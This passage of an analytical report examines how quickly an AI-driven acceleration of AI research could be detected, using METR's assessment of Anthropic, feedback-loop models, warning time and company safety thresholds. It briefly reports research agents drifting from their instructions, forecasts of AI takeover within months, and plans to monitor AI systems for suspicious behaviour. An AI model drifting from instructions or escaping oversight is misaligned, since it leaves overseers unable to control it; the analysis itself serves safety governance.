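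The share doesn't directly measure the speedup either. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, output would increase by only 35%. The true uplift could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's output.

Choosing which experiment to run next may be harder to automate than running it. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude chose better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose worse than usual at such points, so these rates probably overstate how often Claude would do better in ordinary work.

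### Tests of AI working alone

Testing whether AI can make discoveries without people could give the earliest warning, before a company relies on AI to do so. In July 2026, researchers reported a test in which AI agents carried out two AI research projects. The people who did the original research rejected both resulting papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what would be good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design and struggled to back out of dead ends. They also kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions.

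A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways, so the problems were not limited to one system. But each test is useful only for a short time, because the training data of later models may include information about the answer.

The failures are consistent with a large uplift at Anthropic, because a researcher who supplies the idea and notices when an experiment is going wrong can gain a lot from a model that would fail alone. The test also covered only two papers, and Anthropic's staff use internal models that may be stronger. But the test suggests that human judgment was still an important input in mid-2026. If so, uplift depends on how much of their time researchers spend on work that doesn't require that judgment.

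Longer tests may reveal abilities that short ones miss. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts at a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and some attempts lasted eight days. Automatic scoring can exaggerate what agents contribute. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

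### Which indicators lead the trend

All of these measures can produce a result well before the 13 to 20 months it may take to confirm a speedup from the trend. The times below are rough and start when researchers get a better model.

| Indicator | Time to a result | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task trial comparing two models | Weeks | Either, because one task may not represent research |
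| Trial with and without AI | About six months | Missing a large uplift |
| Staff survey | Weeks | False alarm |
| Code volume | About three months | False alarm |
| Share of research led by AI | About two months | False alarm |
| Test of AI working alone | Weeks | Missing uplift from people working with AI |

The actual lead at Anthropic was shorter. Kwa's estimate came out four months before METR's assessment. The underlying code volume had already reached 5.8 times its old level by early 2026, but outsiders got these figures only when Anthropic chose to publish them.

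Fixed-task trials look the most promising, because evaluators can repeat them with each new model and participants have little reason to drop out. They would need a much wider range of tasks, including some that depend on judgment. Survey estimates and code volume are better as reasons to investigate than as alarms, since both can rise a lot while the speed of progress barely changes.

Direct measures can also make trend tests faster. In the earlier random-walk example, getting the date of the change from outside the data cut the wait from about 15 months to six. An analyst could get that date from a jump in measured uplift, after allowing for the months between research and a finished model. The analyst would have to fix both the date and the allowance before seeing the later scores, because adjusting either afterward would mean searching the scores for the date again.

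## Whether an acceleration could be largely complete before it is confirmed

An acceleration could be mostly over by the time anyone confirms it if the detection delay is about as long as the acceleration. For Anthropic's speedup, the delay was about 10 months for insiders and 13 for outsiders. A steady speedup can last for years, so the delay is short by comparison. A feedback loop might last 6 to 16 months, and a 13-month delay would be 0.8 to 2.2 times as long.

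### A steady speedup

Suppose progress runs at $k$ times the old rate from the onset. After a delay of $D$ months, models have advanced as far as they would have in $kD$ months on the old trend. The extra progress made before confirmation is therefore

$$(k-1)\,D$$

months of progress at the old rate. METR's estimate of 1.9 came after 13 months, which gives $0.9 \times 13 = 11.7$ months. By the time outsiders learned of the speedup, Anthropic's models were almost a year ahead of the old trend. The ends of METR's 95% interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 6.5 and 23 months.

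A delay of this kind uses up only part of the time available. If a dangerous capability was five years away at the old rate, progress at a steady 1.9 times that rate would reach it in 32 months, so confirming the acceleration after 13 months would leave 19 months.

Each month of delay matters more when the speedup is larger, but analysts can detect larger speedups sooner. The table applies the formula above to the earlier minimum delays for an old rate of 15 points a year. All figures are in months.

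| New rate divided by old rate | Delay, measurement error only | Extra progress | Delay, random walk only | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The two effects roughly cancel. Even with a good monitoring rule, a steady speedup of any of these sizes would put models 4 to 12 months ahead before the rule detected it.

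### A feedback loop

In the standard model of a feedback loop, the growth rate of software capability $S$ is proportional to its level raised to a power $p$:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{\,p}$$

If $p$ is zero, capability doubles at regular intervals. If $p$ is positive, each doubling takes $2^{-p}$ times as long as the one before. The times then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so if the first doubling takes $T_1$ months, the whole series takes

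$$T = \frac{T_1}{1-2^{-p}}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes three months and the acceleration takes six months to detect. At $p = 0.3$, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, so the series lasts $3/0.188 = 16$ months, and ten months remain after confirmation. At $p = 1$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the series lasts $3/0.5 = 6$ months and ends just as the acceleration is confirmed.

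Taken literally, the series ends with infinite capability. In reality it would stop earlier, because there is a physical limit to how much any software can get out of a given amount of hardware. The table also shows when the tenth doubling would be complete, by which point capability would have grown about a thousandfold.

| $p$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | End of the series (months) | Ten doublings complete (months) | Doublings by month six |
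|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 1.2 | Never | 78 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | Never | 30 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 16 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 0.51 | 0.7 | 10 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.0 | All ten |

After six months, the first four cases have produced almost the same progress, yet the time left until the tenth doubling ranges from under four months to six years. Suppose the old trend was a ninefold annual increase in effective compute, as Cotra assumes, and a gain of 15 index points a year. Each doubling then adds 4.7 points, so the steady-doubling and $p = 0.3$ cases differ by 1.2 points at month six, less than the standard error of a single score. An analyst could confirm by then that progress had sped up without knowing whether the speedup was self-reinforcing.

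Most of the progress in a loop also comes late. At $p = 0.3$, more than a third of the time has passed by month six, but fewer than a quarter of the ten doublings have happened. Raising the ceiling by another ten doublings would add only seven weeks.

### How much sooner a steeper path shows up

A fixed six-month delay is a simplification, because a steeper path leaves the old trend sooner. To estimate how much this helps, suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and training compute keeps growing as before. A three-month software doubling then means that overall progress starts at about 1.8 times its old speed. With a standard error of 2 points, six releases a year and one false alarm in 20 years, the minimum delays are:

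| $p$ | Minimum delay (months) | Time left until the tenth doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 6.7 | 71 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Compared with steady doubling, the loop with $p = 1$ triggers the alarm only about five weeks sooner but finishes two years sooner. The early months, when all these paths look alike, determine most of the delay before the alarm.

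At $p = 1$, fewer than three of the ten doublings have happened when the alarm comes, and the rest happen in the following four weeks.

### Training runs, release dates and withheld models

Those minimum delays are based on new scores arriving continuously. In practice, an alarm can come only after evaluators test a new model. If the onset falls just after a release and models come out every two months, the first two scores in the $p = 1$ case provide only about 70% of the evidence the rule requires. The alarm therefore can't come before the third score, which arrives at month six, when the series ends.

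Training time also delays the evidence, but it slows the loop. If every doubling required a new training run of at least one month, ten doublings at $p = 1$ would take 12.5 months instead of six. With two-month runs, they would take 21 months. But some software improvements, such as better tools and supporting programs around an existing model, don't require retraining, and better algorithms can shorten training runs.

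Withholding a model from the public delays outside confirmation without slowing research, because staff can still use it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies also run their AI with far more computing power than outsiders do. If a company kept each new model private for two months, that delay would last a third of a six-month intelligence explosion.

The tests may also stop working when they are most needed. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worried that METR would have almost stopped measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tasks are expensive to build. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were growing steadily or rising sharply. METR's longer tasks, from November 2026, have postponed that problem.

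### What published models imply about duration

A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration in AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, without additional hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether one would follow once AI could do all AI research. The answer depends on $r$, the growth rate of software capability divided by the growth rate of the research effort needed to sustain it. If $r$ is above 1, the AIs doing the research improve faster than the research gets harder, and progress accelerates.

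They estimated software progress from cases such as image recognition, where the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that $r$ is probably above 1 and that the first fully automated research systems could produce far better ones within months.

In the simplest version of the model, where research output is proportional to AI labour, $p = 1 - 1/r$. The $p = 0.3$ case then requires an $r$ of 1.43. The $p = 1$ case requires an infinite $r$, which means that ideas never get harder to find. Otherwise, $p = 1$ could arise only if better software made each AI researcher more able as well as cheaper to run, so it is best treated as an extreme case.

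A later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, concluded that such an explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than a year. Confirmation after 13 months would come too late for an explosion of that kind. The explosion's size depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden estimated by interviewing researchers. Davidson has since agreed with a commenter that those limits are much more uncertain than the paper's simulations allowed, which makes very large explosions more likely.

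#### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI surpasses human coders, then human AI researchers, then humans at nearly everything, all within months in 2027. In the model behind it, each doubling of AI's research uplift takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, all the doublings together would take ten months.

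AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is less aggressive. It puts more weight on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last, so research taste alone would not cause an explosion. In 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the 2027 scenario. The full model projects faster progress because it also includes growing computing power and better coding.

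With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after allowing for factors outside the model, such as automated hardware research. By his adjusted figures, a 13-month delay counted from automated coding would have at least a 30% chance of outlasting the transition to superintelligence.

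The answer depends heavily on the starting point. These forecasts start counting at full automation of coding or research, while the acceleration at Anthropic began well before either. A speedup that builds during partial automation lasts longer and gives analysts more time to notice it.

#### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from the speedup METR found instead of full automation. She argues that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from modestly speeding up research to doubling the pace of progress. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months, and the pace doubles again. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks, so the whole series adds up to a year. She calls this calculation naive and expects limits on software efficiency to end the doublings eventually, though far above today's level.

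In Cotra's series, each doubling of the rate of progress takes half as long as the one before, which holds for any positive $p$. The value of $p$ determines how much progress each doubling of the rate requires. A year's worth of progress at the old rate is 3.2 doublings of effective compute, so a rate that doubles with each such year's worth of progress corresponds to $p \approx 0.3$, as in the milder of the two worked cases. If the pace rose smoothly instead of in steps, the series would total about nine months.

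The result depends heavily on how much progress the first doubling took. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year after October 2025. If doubling the pace took all of that progress, Cotra's series lasts two years instead of one. Her figure is reasonable if AI's contribution was small until the spring of 2026, but the public evidence isn't precise enough to establish when that contribution grew.

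If the pace keeps doubling on her schedule, the next doubling would be complete around May 2027. If analysts again took 13 months to confirm it, they would finish after her series had ended.

#### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

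They reached the 2027 date in several ways. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, even without further acceleration, the milestone arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extrapolating from the uplift that staff reported gives mid-2028. Half of the simulations from their old model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup reached the milestone by February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 made the predicted dates later, because the two speedups together implied less growth than most of the matching simulations had.

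The filtered result is fragile because it relies on simulations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, from a model whose failure they could not yet explain. An earlier METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), had criticised the sensitivity of that model, which has 33 parameters. Changing only the parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

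Other forecasts also imply a short acceleration. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and a better than even chance within three years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts aren't independent, since they all draw on METR's assessment.

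### The case for a slower acceleration

Research needs computing power to test ideas, and software can't create more chips. Suppose labour has weight $w$ in research, experiment compute has the rest, and the supply of compute is fixed. The power in the loop then falls from $1 - 1/r$ to

$$p = w - \frac{1}{r}$$

With equal weights and an $r$ of 1.43, $p$ drops from 0.3 to −0.2. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, so there is no explosion. Progress would accelerate only if $r$ were above 2.

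Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the original $p$ applies again. This is plausible for small experiments that test whether an idea works. It is less plausible for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, because a company testing those will use all the compute it has.

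The estimate of $r$ may also be too high. Eth and Davidson measured research effort by counting researchers, but those researchers had more computing power each year. Compute for experiments probably grew faster than headcount. If so, total research input also grew faster than headcount, and the same software progress implies a lower $r$.

#### What the speedup at Anthropic reveals about compute

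Anthropic's experience is some evidence against the strongest form of this objection. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that progress there roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI in METR's view, while growth in training compute did not speed up. Extra research labour can therefore help a good deal without faster growth in compute. AI's research labour also grew more per point on the capability index than Davidson had expected, which strengthens the feedback loop.

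But Davidson thinks two more moderate versions of the objection could still be right. Compute might cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test this. Many algorithmic advances might also appear only when companies train at a larger scale, in which case software progress would slow if compute stopped growing. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the following 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but that "it could still go either way."

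A cap on the software growth rate would matter most in the most extreme cases. If the rate can't exceed three times its starting value, then at $p = 1$ the loop reaches the cap after four months, and ten doublings take 15.7 months instead of six. At $p = 0.3$, it reaches the cap after more than ten months, and ten doublings take 16 months instead of 14. With this cap, the value of $p$ hardly affects the duration, and in both cases a six-month delay leaves about ten months before the ten doublings are complete.

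#### Diminishing returns and gradual automation

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much diminishing returns matter. In its model for the 2027 scenario, the project had in effect assumed that software progress never gets harder, so a permanent twofold uplift would permanently double the speed of progress. Correcting this and assuming a smaller uplift from early AI systems delayed the expected date of a superhuman coder by about two years. Including experiment compute delayed it by another year.

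The recent speedup may also have a temporary cause, such as the rapid growth in reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo favoured that explanation in December 2025. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the faster trend was the upturn that theory predicts a year or two before time horizons go to infinity. METR's later evidence makes it more likely that AI contributed to the speedup, but a temporary boost could still explain part of the increase that Cotra extrapolates.

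Forecasts made before METR's assessment left more room for a slow transition. In the simpler model in METR's February note, AI research reaches 99% automation around 2032. If AI takes over the work gradually until then, a 13-month delay is less than a fifth of the process. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still saw a 6% chance that AI able to do almost everything would not exist by 2050. Timelines have since shortened, and Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

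In September, the writer Ramez Naam doubted in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that AI improving itself would lead to a sudden takeoff. By METR's later estimate, progress at Anthropic had by then been running at nearly twice its old rate for about a year. METR's finding doesn't refute Naam, because a doubling of speed is far short of an explosion. But the early months of an explosion could look much like a doubling from outside.

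### Which assumptions make the answer yes

We count an acceleration as largely complete once five of the ten doublings have happened. The table shows how many months that takes for three lengths of the first doubling. If confirmation takes longer than that, the acceleration will be largely complete before it is confirmed.

| $p$ | First doubling takes 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
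| −0.26 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| 0.51 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

If the first doubling takes three months and confirmation is delayed by six, an acceleration would be largely complete before it is confirmed only at $p = 1$, and then only barely. With the 13-month delay of outsiders in 2026, this would happen at $p = 0.3$ and above. Insiders, whose delay is 10 months, would confirm an acceleration with $p = 0.3$ just before its halfway point.

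If the first doubling takes six months, a 13-month delay is too long only at $p = 1$. If it takes six weeks, a 13-month delay is too long in every row, including those without a feedback loop. But such a fast start would be easier to detect, so the delay would probably be shorter than 13 months.

If speed is capped at three times its starting level and the first doubling takes three months, the halfway point moves to about nine months at $p = 1$ and stays at 10.3 months at $p = 0.3$. With the cap, a six-month delay in confirmation would end before the halfway point in both cases, but a 13-month delay would still end after it.

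If compute limits or diminishing returns push $p$ to zero or below, the acceleration would not be largely complete before it is confirmed, unless progress starts out very fast. A long delay in confirming it would still matter, because with steady three-month doublings, software would be about 20 times as capable by month 13.

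## Warning time and the rules that trigger a response

*Usable warning time* is the time between an alarm and AI reaching a dangerous level, minus the time a response takes. If AI will reach that level eight months after the alarm, and companies need six months to tighten security and agree on limits, the usable warning time is two months. If it is negative, the response comes too late.

The table applies this to the feedback loops from the previous section, where the first doubling of software capability takes three months. It treats the tenth doubling as the danger point and assumes a good statistical rule raises the alarm at the minimum delay. All times are in months.

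| $p$ | Time left at the alarm | Usable warning, one-month response | Usable warning, six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

A faster response helps as much as an earlier alarm. In the $p = 0.3$ case, preparing so that a response takes one month instead of six adds five months of usable warning, nearly as much as detecting the acceleration on the day it began would add.

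Warning time also shrinks faster than progress speeds up, because responses don't speed up with it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model tests that may fail to reveal how dangerous an AI system is. If the tests have a constant sensitivity $r$, the chance that they have revealed the crossing of a threshold by the time AI is $x$ units past it is

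$$1 - e^{-rx}$$

With $r = 0.2$ per index point, AI gets an average of five points past the threshold before a test shows the crossing. Suppose the real danger begins 30 points past the threshold, which leaves 25 points after detection. At 15 points a year, AI covers those 25 points in 20 months, leaving 14 months after a six-month response. At 30 points a year, it covers them in ten months, leaving four months after the response.

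### How a trigger's wording adds delay

The leading AI companies publish safety policies with thresholds at which they would take extra precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for automated AI research at three companies.

| Company and version | Speed required | Duration | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | As much progress in one year as in two | "Plausible" that automation explains a substantial part |
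| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Several months" | AI must cause it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" from historical rates | Not stated | AI must have been used to cause it |

OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, like the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, completed in just four weeks. The definition requires several months of such progress, so a company can't confirm that it has been met any sooner. Google DeepMind gives no number or duration, so its threshold could be the first of the three to trigger a response or the last, depending on who interprets it.

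A rule can add more delay if it requires evidence that AI caused the speedup, since identifying the cause has taken longer than detecting the speedup. Anthropic asks only whether a large contribution from automation is plausible, which is much quicker to establish than causation.

Anthropic's threshold also differs in that it applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can be met before a year of results is available.

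Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the new threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is still a doubling of the pace of progress, but measured against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second baseline can raise the threshold. If Anthropic's old rate was 15.5 points a year, the threshold would be 31, but it would rise to 40 if the company decided that a later period at 20 points a year owed little to AI.

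The next table shows when two of these definitions would be met in the same feedback loops if capability could be measured continuously and without error. For Anthropic's definition, we use a strict reading in which the doubling must hold on average over the past year. For OpenAI's, we take "several months" to mean three. Times are in months from the onset.

| Event | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
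|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over the past year is double the old rate | Never | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Progress over the past three months is five times the old rate | Never | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Tenth doubling is complete | 30 | 14.0 | 6.0 |

At $p = 0.3$, a statistical rule could detect the acceleration after 5.9 months despite noisy scores. Even with perfect scores, the fivefold definition takes more than twice as long to meet, which leaves three weeks before the tenth doubling. If the doublings are steady, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast as before, so neither definition is ever met, although software becomes a thousand times as capable in two and a half years.

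### A common threshold for all companies

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check and all three companies could accept. They propose that a company has crossed it when its AI progress has been at least five times faster than the old trend for at least three months.

They chose these numbers because they make Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both equal to one extra year of progress. A year at twice the old rate produces $(2-1) \times 1 = 1$ extra year, and three months at five times the old rate produces $(5-1) \times 0.25 = 1$. OpenAI's version requires more advanced AI because the extra progress has to come in less time, so a company that accepts either threshold should accept this one as a minimum. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to be compatible with it.

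The rule compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}, \qquad \frac{r_{n,k}}{r_0} \ge 5, \qquad t_n - t_{n-k} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

Here $C_n$ is the newest model's capability score, $t_n$ is its release date and $r_0$ is the company's baseline rate. The comparison goes back $k$ frontier models, normally just enough to span three months. Anterola and colleagues suggest using the ECI for the scores.

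They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, reading approximate scores from the charts in Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days before it. The score had risen from 145 to 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.29, which is also too low.

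Mythos Preview would have needed a score of 175 to reach a ratio of 5. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the actual result was more than three standard errors short, so measurement error is unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

The same margin makes the rule very insensitive to smaller speedups. For two models released three months apart, error alone would push the ratio above 5 about once in 18,000 comparisons if the speed of progress hadn't changed, and the rule would signal only about once in 500 comparisons if it had doubled. A company could progress at four times its old rate indefinitely, gaining three extra years of progress every year, and cross the threshold only by chance. A rule like this is better suited to triggering a drastic measure, where a false alarm would be very damaging, than to giving a first warning.

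#### Why the baseline is fixed

Anterola and colleagues insist on estimating the baseline from a fixed period, such as 2024. If analysts kept updating the baseline, a continuous acceleration would raise it too, and might never count as a break in the trend. For example, if the speed of progress doubled every year, it would always be twice the previous year's speed and never reach the fivefold threshold. It would pass that threshold during the third year if analysts compared it with a fixed starting year instead.

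A fixed baseline requires scores that stay comparable for years. Adding benchmarks can change the measured slope, so evaluators would have to check whether each addition changes their conclusion.

#### A backward-looking rule

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is backward-looking. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so the score can't show how much the model will speed up later research. By the time the rule is triggered, a company may already be using the new model to speed up its research further. Anterola and colleagues say this makes the rule conservative, and therefore acceptable as a minimum, but it is a serious weakness for a company that needs time to respond.

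Companies could also delay a release to stay below the threshold, as the paper notes. A gain of 30 points in 134 days would just reach a ratio of 5. Holding the model back for another 60 days would lower the ratio to 3.5, even though staff could use the model the whole time. The preferred date in the paper is therefore when a model became available internally, but outsiders may need an audit to learn that date.

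The formula doesn't test whether AI caused the speedup. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for other causes, such as a jump in computing power, but argue that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause. For example, defences against cyberattacks have less time to catch up either way.

### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July and put the speedup below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, but believed AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

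In its November review, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, as successive versions of its prospectus for selling shares to the public show.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
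| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to do so in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The determination is therefore compatible with the previous day's system card, which assessed a single model.

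Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already showed a crossing, but that depends on the baseline. By METR's main estimates, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, which is nearly a doubling. Without AI, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made progress only 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. For that ratio to reach 2 with AI still responsible for 80% of the increase, progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast as before. METR's range of uncertainty is wide enough that a crossing may or may not have occurred.

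Because its policy could be triggered by an expectation, Anthropic could act without settling this question. The company explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". The declaration still came 13 months after the estimated onset and almost four months after the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible. The words "or expect" had been in the policy since at least April. In August, Anthropic's private central estimate was already just below 2, so a small further increase would have taken it past the threshold.

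The clause may have failed to produce an earlier alarm partly because it leaves "expect" undefined. The word could mean a 30% or a 90% chance, within three months or two years. An expectation rule would be more useful if the company had to publish a probability for a stated period on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter. Outsiders could then check whether its past forecasts had been accurate.

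Forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine than scores. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts for future models, and the November filing doesn't identify the models or give the size or date of the expected speedup. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic's judgment. That is less worrying when a company says it has met a threshold than when it says it hasn't, because it has little reason to exaggerate a finding that calls for more precautions, though it might still benefit from impressing investors with its rate of progress.

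### Choosing how much evidence to require

Scientific confirmation usually means being wrong no more than about 5% of the time, but a decision-maker may have good reason to act on weaker evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that an acceleration is real, $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm, and $L$ the loss from failing to respond to a real acceleration, compared with responding. Responding has an expected cost of $(1-q)C$ from possible false alarms, while waiting has an expected cost of $qL$ from possible misses. Responding is better when

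$$q > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a company is considering a two-month pause in its largest training run. The pause would cost $2 billion if progress had not sped up. If progress had doubled in speed, failing to pause would cause an expected loss of $18 billion. (These figures are invented, and real estimates of $L$ would be far more uncertain.) The company should pause once the probability of a doubling exceeds $2/(2+18)$, or 10%.

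If the company's analysts start with a probability of 5%, they need evidence that multiplies the odds by only 2.1 to reach 10%, but by 361 to reach 95%. How much longer it takes to reach 95% depends on the noise. The next table shows how long a real doubling would take, on average, to provide enough evidence. It uses the earlier example of a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year and assumes that the date of the possible change is known.

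| Probability required | Measurement error only (months) | Random walk only (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 15.7 |

At a threshold of 10%, up to nine in ten pauses could be false alarms. The rule allows this because a missed acceleration is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary pause.

The July models at Anthropic show how much the threshold matters. A researcher who thought there had probably been no crossing might still have put the probability of one at 30% or 40%. That would be well above a 10% threshold but would not count as a crossing under a rule that required more than 50%.

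Waiting changes $L$ as well as $q$. If the company pauses so late that it can prevent only $6 billion of losses, the required probability rises from 10% to 25%. Once the usable warning time has run out, a response may prevent too little to be worth its cost, however certain the acceleration is. More evidence is valuable only if the company can get it while a response would still work.

### The case against low thresholds

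A pause can cost much more than the computing time it wastes. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investment to its rivals, and a less careful company may take the lead. If these effects raised the cost of a false alarm from $2 billion to $12 billion, the probability required to justify a pause would rise from 10% to 40%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI, and as accepting embedded outside evaluators but not a slowdown by Anthropic alone. In its safety policy, Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. An agreement to pause together would reduce how much ground each company stood to lose to rivals by pausing, and so lower the probability at which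 it should be willing to act.

False alarms also damage credibility. Suppose each one makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next real alarm. If acting on that alarm would save $18 billion, the lost credibility adds as much as $1.8 billion to the cost of a false alarm. With the full $1.8 billion added, the threshold for the pause rises from 10% to 17%. Ho and colleagues simulated a detection method that gave false alarms in 38% of histories with no change. If every signal from it led to a pause, it would soon lose people's trust.

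These are good arguments against pausing on weak evidence, but a company has other options. Each response has its own costs and benefits, so each has its own threshold. The table gives invented figures in billions of dollars. Each step's benefit is what it adds to the steps above it.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss avoided if it is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check of internal data | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
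| Stricter security and monitoring of AI research | 0.3 | 5.7 | 5% |
| Two-month pause in the largest training run | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Year-long halt | 20 | 30 | 40% |

Small first steps can also make later ones easier and faster. A company that has already agreed with its rivals on the terms of a pause, and tested how to stop its training runs safely, can respond much faster when the evidence gets stronger. A false alarm that leads only to an audit does little harm to credibility, and the audit may still find something useful.

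Anthropic's plans for once its threshold is met mostly resemble the second row. According to Zinner, they include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. After declaring the threshold met, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

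A company with graded responses may stop at the easiest ones, because stricter monitoring can look adequate even when the evidence justifies a pause. The company can guard against this by stating in advance what probability or measurement would trigger each further step. Anterola and colleagues note that of 12 published safety policies METR reviewed in 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

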